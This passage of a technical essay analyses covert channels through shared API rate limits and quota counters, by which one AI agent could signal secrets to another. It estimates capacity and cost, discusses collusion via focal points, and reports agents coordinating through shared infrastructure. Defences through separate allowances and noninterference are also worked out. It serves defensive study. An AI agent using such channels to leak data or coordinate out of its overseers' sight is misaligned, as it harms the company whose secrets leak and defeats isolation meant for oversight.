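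Agents can exhaust a monthly cap only once before the quota resets. Gligor calls a channel that transfers a fixed amount of data and then ceases to exist *transient*. A rate per second means little for such a channel, and its capacity is better given as a total number of bits. If the website agent notes the minute in which its requests start to fail, there are 43,201 possible outcomes, one for each minute of a 30-day month and one for no failure. That is log₂ 43,201, or 15.4 bits, and sending them would stop every agent on the account until the next month.

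### Two channels in Secure Xenix

The manual applies Millen's method to two channels in Secure Xenix running on an IBM PS/2. Secure Xenix is a version of Unix built to meet the government's security criteria. Both channels closely resemble a shared rate limit, because the receiver observes whether an ordinary call succeeds or fails.

The first channel uses the *inode table*, a table of limited size in which the system keeps a record for each open file. When the table is full, the receiver can't open a file. The second uses a directory that the receiver tries to delete, which fails if the directory contains anything. In each channel, the time needed for one bit depends on the state that the previous bit left behind, so there are four durations instead of two. The copy of the manual headed *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* includes the diagrams from which they come:

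| Receiver's call before and after | Inode table | Directory |
|---|---|---|
| fails, then fails again | 18 ms | 3,026 ms |
| fails, then succeeds | 18.4 ms | 468 ms |
| succeeds, then succeeds again | 18.2 ms | 446 ms |
| succeeds, then fails | 30 ms | 3,056 ms |

Let *a* and *d* be the times for staying in each of the two states, and *b* and *c* the times for switching between them. Counting sequences as before, but separately for each starting state, gives two equations that combine into

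(1 − *x*⁻ᵃ)(1 − *x*⁻ᵈ) = *x*⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾.

The largest solution gives the capacity. For the inode table it is 47.63 bits per second.

The manual gives a capacity of 0.512 bits per second for the directory, but this appears to be a slip in the last step. Its own solution, *x* = 1.00051598 with time in milliseconds, gives 1,000 log₂ *x* = 0.744 bits per second. The manual's second method also shows that 0.512 is too low. It assumes that all four transitions are equally common and divides one bit by their average duration, which gives 0.572 bits per second. The channel can achieve that rate, so its capacity can't be lower.

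The inode table is far faster on either figure because failing to open a file took 12 milliseconds, while failing to delete the directory took just over three seconds. The simpler method gives 47.28 for the inode table, within one percent of the capacity, because three of the four durations are nearly equal. For the directory, where a failed call takes much longer, it is 23% too low because it ignores that the sender can favour the fast transitions. Gligor prefers Millen's method for this reason, and because it requires the analyst to write down a realistic scenario before calculating anything.

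Gligor also asks for measurements that an independent evaluator can repeat, made with the fastest calls available and no other programs running. An API customer would find this difficult, since the provider's servers are never idle and the customer can't inspect the limiter. The results were rough even on machines that analysts controlled completely. Millen later joked that the field showed its lack of rigour by calling its estimates "bandwidth", which engineers measure in hertz.

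### What a counter reading can carry

A request is either accepted or refused, so observing the outcome gives the receiver at most one bit. A 
counter reading can take hundreds or thousands of values, and the number of bits it can carry then depends mostly on how much quota the sender is willing to use.

Suppose the website agent can see exactly how many units the contract agent has used since the last reading, and nobody else is using the account. If the contract agent can use any number of units, only the size of the bucket limits how much information it can send. If it must average *m* units per reading, it sends the most bits by choosing the pattern of use with the greatest entropy for that average.

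The answer is the geometric distribution, in which every additional unit is less likely than the last by the same factor. The probability of spending *i* units is

*p*(*i*) = (1/(1 + *m*)) · (*m*/(1 + *m*))ⁱ.

The information in an outcome is −log₂ *p*(*i*), which here equals log₂(1 + *m*) + *i* log₂((1 + *m*)/*m*). This grows in a straight line with *i*, so its average depends only on the average of *i*, which is *m*. Substituting *m* for *i* gives the bound:

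(1 + *m*) log₂(1 + *m*) − *m* log₂ *m* bits per reading.

No other pattern with the same average can carry more bits. By Gibbs' inequality, the entropy of any distribution *q* is at most the average of −log₂ *p*(*i*) under *q*, which equals the expression above when *q* has the same average as *p*. A real bucket also has a maximum, which lowers the bound a little.

| Average spend per reading | Bits per reading | Bits per unit spent |
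|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2 | 2 |
| 10 units | 4.83 | 0.48 |
| 100 units | 8.09 | 0.08 |

When *m* is large, using ten times as much quota adds about 3.3 bits. Without noise, many small signals therefore use much less quota than a few large ones to send the same number of bits. Cutting each agent's quota by 90% lowers this bound by only a few bits per reading.

A unit is one request for the requests counter and one token for an exact token counter, such as the one in OpenAI's sample headers. A sender that uses an average of 10,000 tokens between readings of the token counter could convey up to 14.7 bits per reading.

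Anthropic rounds its token counters to multiples of 1,000, which lowers the bound. If the sender uses 10,000 tokens on average, the reading moves by an average of ten steps, and the bound drops from 14.7 bits to 4.83. With an average of 1,000 tokens, it drops from 11.4 bits to 2. With 100 tokens, it drops from 8.1 bits to 0.48, which isn't zero because even a small request sometimes carries the level past a rounding boundary. The calculation assumes the sender doesn't know how close the level is to the next boundary. That seems reasonable for Claude Fable 5.2, whose bucket refills past about eight boundaries every second even in the Start tier.

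A counter with 501 possible readings can carry at most log₂ 501, or 9.0 bits, however much quota the sender uses. Without rounding, the ceiling would be 18.9 bits. Rounding therefore removes about half the capacity at the ceiling and most of it when the sender uses little quota, a loss of about ten bits in both cases.

Rounding one number in a response also doesn't limit what the others can carry. Gligor's simplest way to account for parallel channels is to add their bandwidths. In the Start tier, the requests counter for Claude Fable 5.2 has 4,001 possible values, input tokens 501 and output tokens 101, so together they can carry at most 27.6 bits per response. Almost half of that comes from the requests counter, which appears to be exact.

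The reset times in the headers could also undo the rounding. They use a standard format that permits fractions of a second, but Anthropic doesn't specify how many digits it includes. A time in whole seconds would be less precise than the rounded counter, because the bucket gains more than 8,000 tokens per second. A time in milliseconds would reveal the level to within about eight tokens. An evaluator can check the precision by looking at a single response.

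### Other agents as noise

So far, we have assumed that only the sender uses the account. On a real account, other agents' requests are mixed in with the contract agent's.

Millen's 1987 paper includes a small example of how other users' activity can limit capacity. A machine has two states, and each user's only command flips the state. The receiver sees only the current state. If the other users flip it an even number of times with probability *q*, the capacity is 1 − *H*(*q*) bits per trial, where *H*(*q*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. The capacity is 0.53 bits when *q* is 0.9, 0.03 bits when *q* is 0.6, and zero when *q* is 0.5.

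Noise from other users can close a channel completely only if their behaviour is perfectly balanced and the receiver neither controls it nor knows what it was. If the receiver knows how often the other users flipped the state, it can correct for the flips and recover the full bit.

A token counter has no such balancing point, because more use by the contract agent always lowers the expected reading. A common approximation treats the usage of both the sender and the other agents as Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. If the sender's usage between readings has standard deviation *s* and everyone else's has standard deviation *n*, the capacity is

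½ log₂(1 + *s*²/*n*²) bits per reading.

A signal ten times as large as the noise carries 3.3 bits per reading, and one equal to the noise carries half a bit. A signal a tenth as large as the noise carries about 0.007 bits, so conveying one bit takes about 140 readings. For weak signals, halving *s* cuts the capacity to about a quarter. The capacity reaches zero only if the sender's usage doesn't vary. A busy account therefore slows the channel without closing it, and two agents with enough time could still pass a short message.

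Usage protects the account only when the receiver can't predict it, so the average level of traffic doesn't appear in the formula. An honest agent that uses exactly 50,000 tokens every minute adds no noise, because the receiver can subtract that amount.

The channel's capacity can also exceed the Gaussian figure, because Gaussian noise leaves a channel less capacity than any other noise with the same variance. Real agents' traffic leaves more because it is irregular. Agents may stop overnight or pause while a person reviews their work, and the channel is almost noiseless during those hours. An evaluator who averages the noise over a whole day would miss these quiet periods.

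Gligor took a strict view for similar reasons. Gligor and Tsai had found that other processes could reduce the bandwidth of typical operating-system channels by up to about 75%, but the reduction depended on the machine and its load. Under the manual, analysts therefore leave noise out when they calculate the maximum. For an API account, the noiseless bound is the figure to use when deciding whether a channel is acceptable, and the noisy estimate indicates what a pair of agents might achieve under typical conditions.

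### A shared first-come-first-served queue

Ghassami and Kiyavash (2017) calculated the exact capacity of a related system in *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers*. Two network users who can't communicate directly send packets through the same queue, which handles them in order of arrival. In each of a series of equal time slots, each user may send one packet or none, and the queue forwards one packet. If both users send in the same slot, the packet from the user receiving the covert message goes first.

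The receiver never sees the sender's packets, but it can count them by measuring how long its own are delayed. If the queue always has packets waiting, each packet the sender adds between two of the receiver's packets delays the second one by one slot. The receiver can therefore tell exactly how many packets the sender added, but not in which slots they arrived. If it sends its own packets more often, it gets more detail about when the sender's packets arrived.

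The queue limits how much the channel can carry. If the two users together send more than one packet per slot on average, the queue grows without end. If they send fewer, it sometimes runs empty, and the receiver's count becomes unreliable. They do best when their combined rate approaches one packet per slot. Ghassami and Kiyavash proved that the channel's capacity under this constraint is 0.8114 bits per slot. At that rate, the receiver sends a packet in about 59% of the slots and the sender in about 41%.

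The paper then adds a third user, who sends packets at random, independently of the other two. The receiver can still count the packets that arrived between its own, but can't tell whose they were. The third user also takes up room in the queue, so the first two have to send less. Solving the paper's formula for a third user who sends in a tenth of the slots gives a capacity of about 0.52 bits per slot, more than a third lower than with only two users.

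The 0.8114 figure doesn't apply to a token bucket, because a bucket admits or refuses requests immediately, while a queue delays them. As long as the bucket has enough units, the receiver's requests take the same time whatever the sender has done, so the receiver learns nothing unless it can read a counter. With a counter reading, it can measure the sender's usage without sending a constant stream of its own requests. The sender can also vary the size of a request, which might use 10 tokens or 100,000, instead of only choosing whether to send a packet.

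The queue channel works best when there is always a backlog. Similarly, a token bucket keeps a trace of past use only while it isn't full. The trace is more likely to last until the next reading if the account's total use is close to its limit, but much of that use probably comes from other agents, which adds noise.

Some gateways and client programs queue requests when the limit is reached instead of letting them fail. An account behind such a program has both a bucket and a queue, so Ghassami and Kiyavash's model applies more directly.

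### An estimate for the Claude API

The pieces can be put together for one documented limit. What follows is an estimate, not a measurement, and several of the inputs are guesses that a customer could replace with figures from its own account. It uses Claude Fable 5.2 in the Start tier, with 500,000 input tokens per minute, and assumes the following:

- The bucket holds a full minute's allowance and gains 8,333 tokens per second.
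- It is a busy hour in which all the agents together use about as much as the limit allows, so the bucket is neither full nor empty for most of the time.
- The website agent gets a counter reading every ten seconds from requests that it would have made anyway.
- The contract agent uses an average of 10,000 tokens between readings, with a standard deviation of the same size.
- The remaining agents send requests of 10,000 tokens each, independently and at random times. They send 7.3 of these between readings on average, which gives their combined usage a standard deviation of about 27,000 tokens.
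- Network delay makes the moment at which a request reaches the limiter uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. Anthropic doesn't publish a figure for this.

Delay matters because the website agent has to account for the refill between two readings, which depends on how much time passed at the limiter. If the time of each reading is uncertain by 0.2 seconds, the interval is uncertain by 0.28 seconds and the refill by about 2,400 tokens, several times the rounding error.

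| Noise included | Bits per reading | Bits per hour | Sender's cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except rounding | 4.83 | 1,740 | $0.017 |
| Network delay | 2.1 | 760 | $0.04 |
| Network delay and other agents | 0.09 | 33 | $0.87 |

The first row is the noiseless bound for ten steps of a thousand tokens, and the other two use the Gaussian approximation. In the first two rows, the other agents are still busy, but the website agent can predict exactly how much they use. The cost includes only the contract agent's input, which is 10,000 tokens, or eight cents, per reading.

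Other agents' traffic reduces the rate far more than delay or rounding does here, from 760 bits an hour to 33, or about one bit every two minutes. The rate also depends heavily on how many tokens the sender uses. If the contract agent used 20,000 tokens per reading and the others correspondingly less, it would convey nearly four times as much, at a cost of about 46 cents per bit. Using the same average number of tokens in occasional large bursts would also help the receiver, though a monitor would notice bursts more easily. The figure of 33 bits an hour is therefore a rough guide to one pattern of use, and only the first row is a bound for that average token use.

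The monthly spending cap may limit the leak before the rate limit does. Using 500,000 input tokens of Claude Fable 5.2 every minute costs $240 an hour, so a Start-tier organization would reach its $500 cap in a little over two hours, even if it paid nothing for output. In that time, the channel could carry about 70 bits with all the noise included, or 3,600 bits with none. A Scale-tier organization has a higher rate limit and a $200,000 cap, so it could run at full speed for about 104 hours.

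The estimate varies between models because their prices and limits differ. The next table repeats the calculation, with all the noise included, for three models in the Start tier. The price of Claude Opus 5.5 is from Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of October 2026. The price of Claude Haiku 5.5 is from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* and applies to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

| Model | Input tokens per minute | Price per million input tokens | Bits per hour | Sender's cost per bit |
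|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 500,000 | $8 | 33 | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000,000 | $4 | 8 | $1.87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2,000,000 | $0.10 | 8 | $0.05 |

Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2 but about twice as much per bit sent, because its rate limit is four times as high. The calculation assumes that honest agents use all the capacity available, so the same 10,000 tokens are harder to distinguish from their traffic. Sending data through Claude Haiku 5.5 is just as slow, but a 128-bit encryption key would cost only about six dollars to send and take around 17 hours.

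Cost is a weak safeguard, partly because the company pays the bill, not the agent. A contract agent that has to read a long document anyway could also signal by choosing when to read each part, which would add nothing to the bill. On OpenAI's API, a request can also count for more tokens toward the rate limit than it uses, so the price of the tokens used doesn't set a minimum cost per bit.

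## When a slow channel is still harmful

At 33 bits an hour, the channel in the last estimate would take about four years to copy a contract of 150,000 characters. A company might reasonably conclude that it has nothing to worry about. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. In the long run, the channel can't carry information reliably any faster than its capacity.
2. The capacity multiplied by the time available therefore limits how much can leak.
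3. The secret is much larger than that amount, so only a small part of it can leak.
4. A small part of the secret does only a small amount of harm.

The first claim is true by definition if the capacity estimate is sound. The others also depend on how long the secret is, how long it stays valuable and what the sender chooses to leak, none of which capacity measures.

### The thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second

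*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the criteria for trusted computers that the US Department of Defense adopted in 1985, set numerical thresholds for channel speed. It counted a channel of more than 100 bits per second as fast, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. A channel of less than 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings, given the possible drawbacks of slowing it down further. Wherever possible, systems were supposed to let administrators audit any channel above 0.1 bits per second by recording the events that would reveal its use.

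Gligor summarizes the recommendations in the 1993 manual:

| Maximum rate | Recommended handling |
|---|---|
| Over 1 bit per second | Eliminate the channel if possible; otherwise reduce it to 1 bit per second or less if possible, and audit it |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Eliminate the channel if possible; otherwise audit it |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | None |

The criteria required only that a system be able to audit its covert storage channels, not that anyone turn the auditing on.

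By these standards, the API channel looks unimportant. The three estimates for Claude Fable 5.2 are 0.48 bits per second with only rounding, 0.21 with network delay added, and 0.009 with the other agents' traffic added as well. All are below 1 bit per second, and the last is less than a tenth of the rate at which the standards require any handling.

Gligor concedes that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. They rested on two judgements. One was that closing channels can slow a system down, and that 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments. The other was that a system that leaks as fast as an old terminal can print is hard to call secure. Neither judgement depends on what the secret is. Even a channel at 0.1 bits per second carries 8,640 bits a day, or about a thousand characters of plain text.

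Designers of systems for AI agents, such as *AgenticOS*, still judge covert channels by their capacity. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026), which describes a monitor for everything an agent sends out, holds that any claim about a covert channel is a claim about its capacity. The monitor keeps a ledger of how much could have leaked, including through encodings it doesn't recognize. This is an advantage of the capacity approach, since a bound on bits applies whatever the encoding.

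### Satellite images and encryption keys

Gligor uses two examples to show that the right limit depends on the application. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each with 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "fast" rate, could leak one image in roughly 200 seconds. In an hour it would leak 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection. Leaking all of them would take more than three weeks, and an administrator reviewing the audit records would very probably notice. Gligor considers the threat negligible and would tolerate 10,000 bits per second or more, although information about the images' origin might need separate protection.

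In the second example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour login session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in just under 11 minutes, so the key would be exposed for most of the session. An audit would also find little evidence of the leak. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second instead, at which leaking a full key would take almost nine hours. The limits in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

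Even a limit of 0.002 bits per second is probably too high. In eight hours, the channel would carry 57 of the key's 64 bits, and anyone who knew them could find the rest by trying at most 128 keys. Even after the key expires, an eavesdropper can use it to decrypt whatever they recorded while it was in use. Leaking most of a key can therefore do nearly as much harm as leaking all of it, whereas 18 satellite images are worth about 18 times as much as one.

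The next table applies two of the rates above to secrets of different lengths. It assumes the channel reaches its full capacity and the contract takes eight bits per character.

| What leaks | Bits | At 0.1 bits per second | At 33 bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| One name from a list of 1,000 | 10 | 100 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 64-bit key | 64 | 11 minutes | 1.9 hours |
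| 128-bit key | 128 | 21 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Contract of 150,000 characters | 1,200,000 | 139 days | 4 years |
| One satellite image | 2,097,152 | 243 days | 7 years |

This channel could leak a password quoted in the contract, but not the whole contract. At 33 bits an hour, a Start-tier organization would reach its monthly spending cap after about 70 bits, which is just enough to leak a 64-bit key.

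Gligor also considers who could receive the leak. A channel of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable on a system that handles only Secret and Top Secret data, if nothing can leak to anyone below the Secret level. The same channel could be unacceptable if the system also serves people with lower clearances. For the same reason, the company should worry more about a website agent that talks to the public than about a second agent in the legal department. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can set the right limit for a customer, because neither knows what the customer's agents handle.

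### The small message criterion

A year after the manual appeared, two researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory showed that capacity can be misleading even as a measure of how much gets through. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel without noise in which the first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the long-run rate is

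lim *n* / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0.

The channel has zero capacity, but it delivers four bits in 15 units of time without error. Another of their examples also has zero capacity, but it carries 100 bits perfectly in the first unit of time and only noise after that, so it could leak a 64-bit key immediately.

Capacity describes how a channel performs as messages become very long, so it is useful for assessing leaks of large files but of little use for a short, sensitive message.

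A monthly spending cap is a real example. As calculated earlier, the minute in which the cap takes effect can convey 15.4 bits once a month. That averages about 0.000006 bits per second, roughly 17,000 times below the lower American threshold, but it is enough to identify one customer in a list of 43,000.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a *small message criterion* for use alongside capacity. It covers a message's length in bits, the time it takes to arrive, and its fidelity, or how accurately it arrives. A designer decides which combinations are tolerable and might require, for instance, that no 10-bit message get through within a week with more than a certain accuracy. The designer can tighten the criterion when the secrets become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang don't recommend particular values.

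The criterion can be applied to the busy Claude account from the last section. Suppose the message is one bit, and the contract agent's average use differs by 20,000 tokens per reading depending on whether the answer is yes or no. The other agents' traffic and the network delay are as before, the website agent knows what the average traffic is, and both answers are equally likely. Averaging over more readings gives:

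| Readings | Time | Chance that the website agent gets the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 minute | 82% |
| 20 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 95% |
| 40 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 99% |

A capacity of 33 bits an hour corresponds to one bit every 109 seconds, but sending a single bit reliably takes longer. Long messages can approach the capacity because a good code spreads the protection against errors over many bits, which isn't possible with only one. For short messages, capacity can overstate or understate the actual speed. Here, the extra time for a single bit doesn't help the company much, since most one-bit secrets last longer than seven minutes.

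### Choosing what to leak

Schroeder de Witt argues that leaking a small part of a secret can do more than a small amount of harm. An agent that can reason about a customer's record may look for the most damaging part to leak, whereas an ordinary program with a leak has no reason to prefer that part to any other. Schroeder de Witt's examples include whether a person has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. Each of these is a *predicate*, a statement about the data that is either true or false, so one bit is enough to convey its value, however long the record is.

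The bit is useless to a receiver that doesn't know which question it answers. Schroeder de Witt argues that the agents may be able to settle this without using the channel, because they share a lot of background knowledge. Some choices stand out to anyone with that knowledge, and game theorists call them *focal points* or *Schelling points*. For example, two friends who have to meet in a strange city without arranging a place might both go to the main railway station. Similarly, if both of the company's agents know that it is negotiating a sale, they may both recognize that outsiders most want to know whether the sale will go ahead, and the channel then has to carry only the answer.

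Lampson's remedy for a channel that can't be closed was to reduce its capacity. This still limits how much information agents can send, but when they can choose what to send, it doesn't necessarily limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt calls this the *strategic confinement problem*.

The bit can also select an action. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to Robert Aumann's 1974 work on games, in which a small private signal to each player can determine which of many possible outcomes they reach together. In Gligor's example, a program that prints cheques contains malicious code, and an untrusted user sends it covert signals that influence which cheques it prints. This would be dangerous even though no secret leaks. Similarly, one bit is enough to tell an agent that approves payments to approve the next one.

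One objection is that this is just compression, with the agents' existing common knowledge as the codebook, and that information theory already covers codes agreed in advance. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description but thinks the important point is that the agents choose what to preserve according to the damage it will do. As Schroeder de Witt acknowledges, researchers have for years measured leaks by their value to an adversary, rather than only by their size. In their models, however, the analyst specifies beforehand what the adversary wants, while two agents may find a damaging predicate that the analyst never considered. The theoretical novelty seems modest to me, but Schroeder de Witt is right to warn designers that a low capacity is not enough to show that a leak is harmless.

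According to Schroeder de Witt, the older reasoning still holds if the designer can establish at least one of these conditions:

- The sender is not strategic, so it doesn't select information by its consequences.
- The agents lack the common knowledge or conventions they would need to settle on a harmful predicate.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful predicate available to them.

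A company could meet the first condition if the program with the secrets were a fixed script that runs every night. The condition is much harder to meet with a language model, which nobody can specify completely. The condition on capacity is easy to meet when the harm is spread over many bits, as with the satellite images or a large body of source code, but very hard when leaking one answer causes most of the harm. If a merger has to stay secret for 30 days and has a 50% chance of happening, the channel must carry less than one bit in that time, a rate about 24,000 times lower than the estimated 33 bits an hour. If the merger has only a 10% chance of happening, its entropy is 0.47 bits and the limit falls by about half. As Schroeder de Witt concludes, the designer has to remove the channel for such secrets, because no realistic reduction is enough.

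### Conventions, motives and wider channels

All of this describes what two agents could do if they were able and willing to cooperate. Even if the question is obvious to both, they still have to realize that a shared quota can carry a signal, and agree on when the signal starts and which pattern of use means "yes".

The evidence is mixed on whether language models can reach such agreements unaided. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies focal points among different models that must coordinate without communicating. But picking the same obvious option from a list is easier than inventing a code, and preliminary work that Schroeder de Witt cites suggests success depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. In *Despite Instructions*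 (2026), agents without a codebook learned to communicate covertly through repeated interaction, but they did so in messages they were allowed to send.

A company might create these conditions unintentionally by running both agents on the same model for months with similar instructions. An attacker could also supply the convention through instructions hidden in a document. The need for a convention therefore makes accidental cooperation between two honest agents unlikely, but it protects less against an attacker.

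The agents also need a reason to cooperate. An agent that only wants to summarize contracts sends nothing, however good the channel is. Schroeder de Witt recognizes that suitable goals could keep agents from causing harm, but developers can't yet count on that. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated through shared infrastructure during the company's internal evaluations.

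Even agents with a convention and a motive would usually have a better channel than a quota, such as a shared code repository or ticket system. A 100-character ticket title can hold 800 bits, as much as the quota channel is estimated to carry in a day. Similarly, Gligor's manual leaves aside channels that only administrators could exploit, because administrators have more effective ways to disclose secrets.

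*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, includes a design in which even a slow quota channel matters. The design splits a research task between a private agent, which can read a project's source code but has no network access, and a researcher agent, which can search the internet. The private agent sends the researcher a question of fixed length. If that is the only path between them, the amount of source code that can leak is at most the length of the question, however much the researcher downloads. *L3M* notes that this limit holds only if the designer counts or rules out every other route, including shared files and the number and timing of messages. If both agents call a model through the same API account, their shared quota is one of those routes. A day of signalling through the quota would double the possible leak if the question is 100 bytes, but would add almost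 nothing if the agents share a repository.

### Evidence from AI agents

No one appears to have published an experiment in which language-model agents signal to each other through an API quota. The figures for the Claude API are calculations, and the attacks on Linux's rate limiters used programs that researchers wrote for the purpose.

*HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for agents that share an API's rate limit. The scheduler reads the remaining allowance from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headers and pauses agents when the allowance runs low. After a 429 error, it halves the number of requests that can run at once, then gradually raises the number. It is meant to keep honest agents from interfering with each other, but this kind of scheduler also makes one agent's heavy use delay the others. The paper confirms that ordinary software already reads and reacts to the shared counters, but doesn't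 show that any agent uses them to communicate.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives agents access to services with limited capacity and tells them that a refusal doesn't prove the capacity is zero. The agents must therefore judge a shared limit by what happens to requests, as a receiver would. As the title indicates, the groups left capacity unused despite evidence that more was available. That might mean language models are poor at interpreting such evidence, but the agents weren't trying to decode a message.

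A direct test would need to separate whether the channel works from whether agents would find it and agree on a code without help. Researchers can measure the channel by giving both agents a code and checking whether the receiver does better than chance on an account with normal traffic. The result will probably be close to the calculated capacity. Whether agents would start using the channel on their own is much less certain, and can't be determined by calculating capacity.

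## Whether separate allowances close the channel

If a single bit could give the secret away, slowing the channel isn't enough, and the company has to remove it. The obvious way is to give each agent its own allowance. This works only if the website agent's limiter depends solely on that agent's own requests, so that the contract agent can't change any refusal or counter reading the website agent receives. The settings that Anthropic and OpenAI offer don't automatically meet this condition.

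### Noninterference

Security researchers call this property *noninterference*. Gligor gives the definition that Goguen and Meseguer published in 1982. Let *X* be the sender, *Y* the receiver and *w* any sequence of requests that ends with one from *Y*. Write *Y*(*w*) for the response to that last request, and *w*/*X* for the same sequence with all of *X*'s requests deleted. *X* is noninterfering with *Y* if, for every such sequence,

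*Y*(*w*) = *Y*(*w*/*X*).

In other words, the receiver gets the same responses as it would if the sender had never made a request. *Nickel* (Sigurbjarnarson, Nelson and colleagues) turns this definition into a test for operating systems. The test records what two programs do, deletes one program's actions, replays the rest and compares the outputs. In the paper's example, a system numbers new processes in order. If a program starts two processes and gets the numbers 3 and 5, but the replay gives 3 and 4, the program has learned that the other program started a process in between.

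The shared bucket from the first section fails this test, because deleting the contract agent's request turns the website agent's refusal into an admission.

Now suppose that each agent has its own bucket of half the size, which holds 5 units and gains 1 per second. The website agent's three requests need 4 units each and arrive when its bucket holds 5, 2 and 3 units, so the limiter admits the first and refuses the other two, whatever the contract agent has done. The website agent gets less work done than before, but its refusals now reveal only its own use. The contract agent's request needed 7 units, more than its new bucket can hold, so it would have to split the work into smaller requests.

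The general proof follows from the bucket's formula. When the website agent makes a request, its bucket holds min(*B*, *x* + *rt*) units, and the limiter compares this with the request's cost *c*. The company fixed *B* and *r* in advance. The level *x* is what the website agent's previous request left, *t* is the time since that request, and *c* depends on the size of the new one. The website agent's first request finds a full bucket, so by induction every later response depends only on its own requests, and deleting the contract agent's requests would not change any response. The proof takes the time of each request as given, so it does not cover cases where the contract agent can delay the website agent's requests before they reach the limiter. In those cases, the two agents share something besides the quota.

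Noninterference is a stronger guarantee than zero capacity. Moskowitz and Kang's zero-capacity channels could still deliver a short message, whereas noninterference covers every response, including the first. It also covers delayed effects because, as Gligor points out, the sender's input must not affect *any* later response. A limiter that passes a ten-minute test may therefore still fail because of a monthly quota.

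The *unwinding theorem* lets an analyst check noninterference one action at a time instead of replaying every possible history. Two states of the system are equivalent for the receiver if it would get the same response in both to any request it might make, now or later. Noninterference holds exactly when every action by the sender leaves the system in an equivalent state. For a limiter, the analyst can therefore check whether a single request from the contract agent changes any stored number that could ever affect the website agent. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues automated this check for whole operating systems, and their tool produces a counterexample when it finds a channel. The tool assumes that actions happen one at a time and ignores timing. A company that writes its own limiter could use a similar tool, but customers can't examine a provider's limiter this way.

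Gligor gives matching advice for computer memory. Dividing it permanently among processes or security levels eliminates the resource-exhaustion channel, but some parts will stand idle while others are full. Gligor therefore doesn't recommend partitioning everything, although some resources, such as the names that Unix programs use to find each other, can be divided with almost no drawback.

### Caps and reservations

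The proof requires a *reservation*, an allowance that no other agent can consume. Most provider settings are *caps*, which limit what an agent can use without guaranteeing it anything. Anthropic describes all its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums. According to Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console*, the API checks every request against all applicable workspace and organization limits.

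Anthropic gives the example of an organization with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute that caps one workspace at 30,000. The other workspaces can always use the remaining 10,000, plus whatever the first workspace leaves unused. The cap is a sensible way to stop one team from crowding out the rest, but how much the other workspaces can use still depends on how much the first one uses.

Suppose the company puts its two agents in separate workspaces under this 40,000-token limit. The table shows the most tokens the website agent can use in a minute.

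| Contract agent's use | Website agent's maximum with two caps of 30,000 | Website agent's maximum with two caps of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | (above the contract agent's cap) |

With caps of 30,000, the channel is open whenever the contract agent uses more than 10,000 tokens. With caps of 20,000, the agents can't reach the organization's limit even if both use their full allowance, so only their own caps can stop them. A cap on one agent reserves capacity for the other, provided that the caps on all the account's workspaces add up to no more than the organization's limit. A workspace without its own cap can use the organization's full limit, so leaving even one uncapped means that capacity is no longer reserved.

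The table assumes steady use, but a token bucket also allows bursts, so the workspace buckets' combined capacity must also be no greater than the capacity of the organization's bucket. If it is, the organization's bucket always holds at least as many units as the workspace buckets combined. This is true when all the buckets are full, and it stays true as they refill because the organization's bucket refills at least as fast as the others together. It also stays true when a request is admitted, because the request removes the same number of units from its workspace's bucket and the organization's. So if a workspace's bucket has enough units for a request, the organization's bucket does too.

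But Anthropic doesn't publish the buckets' capacities. Suppose the organization's bucket held only ten seconds' allowance, or 6,667 tokens, while each workspace's bucket held a full minute's allowance of 20,000. A single burst from the contract agent could then empty the organization's bucket while staying within its workspace's cap. This can't happen if every bucket's capacity is proportional to its limit. A customer can test for this by sending a burst from one workspace and checking whether another gets refusals.

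The argument also assumes that a request never uses more than its workspace's bucket holds. The Claude API counts output tokens as the model writes them, so answers already in progress might take a workspace past its limit. If the contract agent has five answers in progress, each with 2,000 tokens to come, it could overshoot by 10,000 tokens, a tenth of the Start tier's output limit for Claude Fable 5.2. The caps should therefore leave a margin below the organization's limit at least as large as the possible overshoot.

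OpenAI's project limits are caps too. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform*, a project's limit can't exceed what is available to the organization and the project, so the same calculations apply, provided that requests rejected under the project's limit don't count against the organization's. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* instead describes rate limits and monthly spending caps that apply to each workspace. If no organization-wide limit also applies, Mistral's separate workspaces are much closer to separate reservations.

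A company using the Claude API can open a second organization, with its own billing and workspaces, instead of calculating how to divide one organization's limits among agents. Anthropic offers this for separate legal entities or separate billing, not as a way to isolate agents. The new organization may start with lower limits until it has a history of use, and the company has to administer it.

### What the headers reveal

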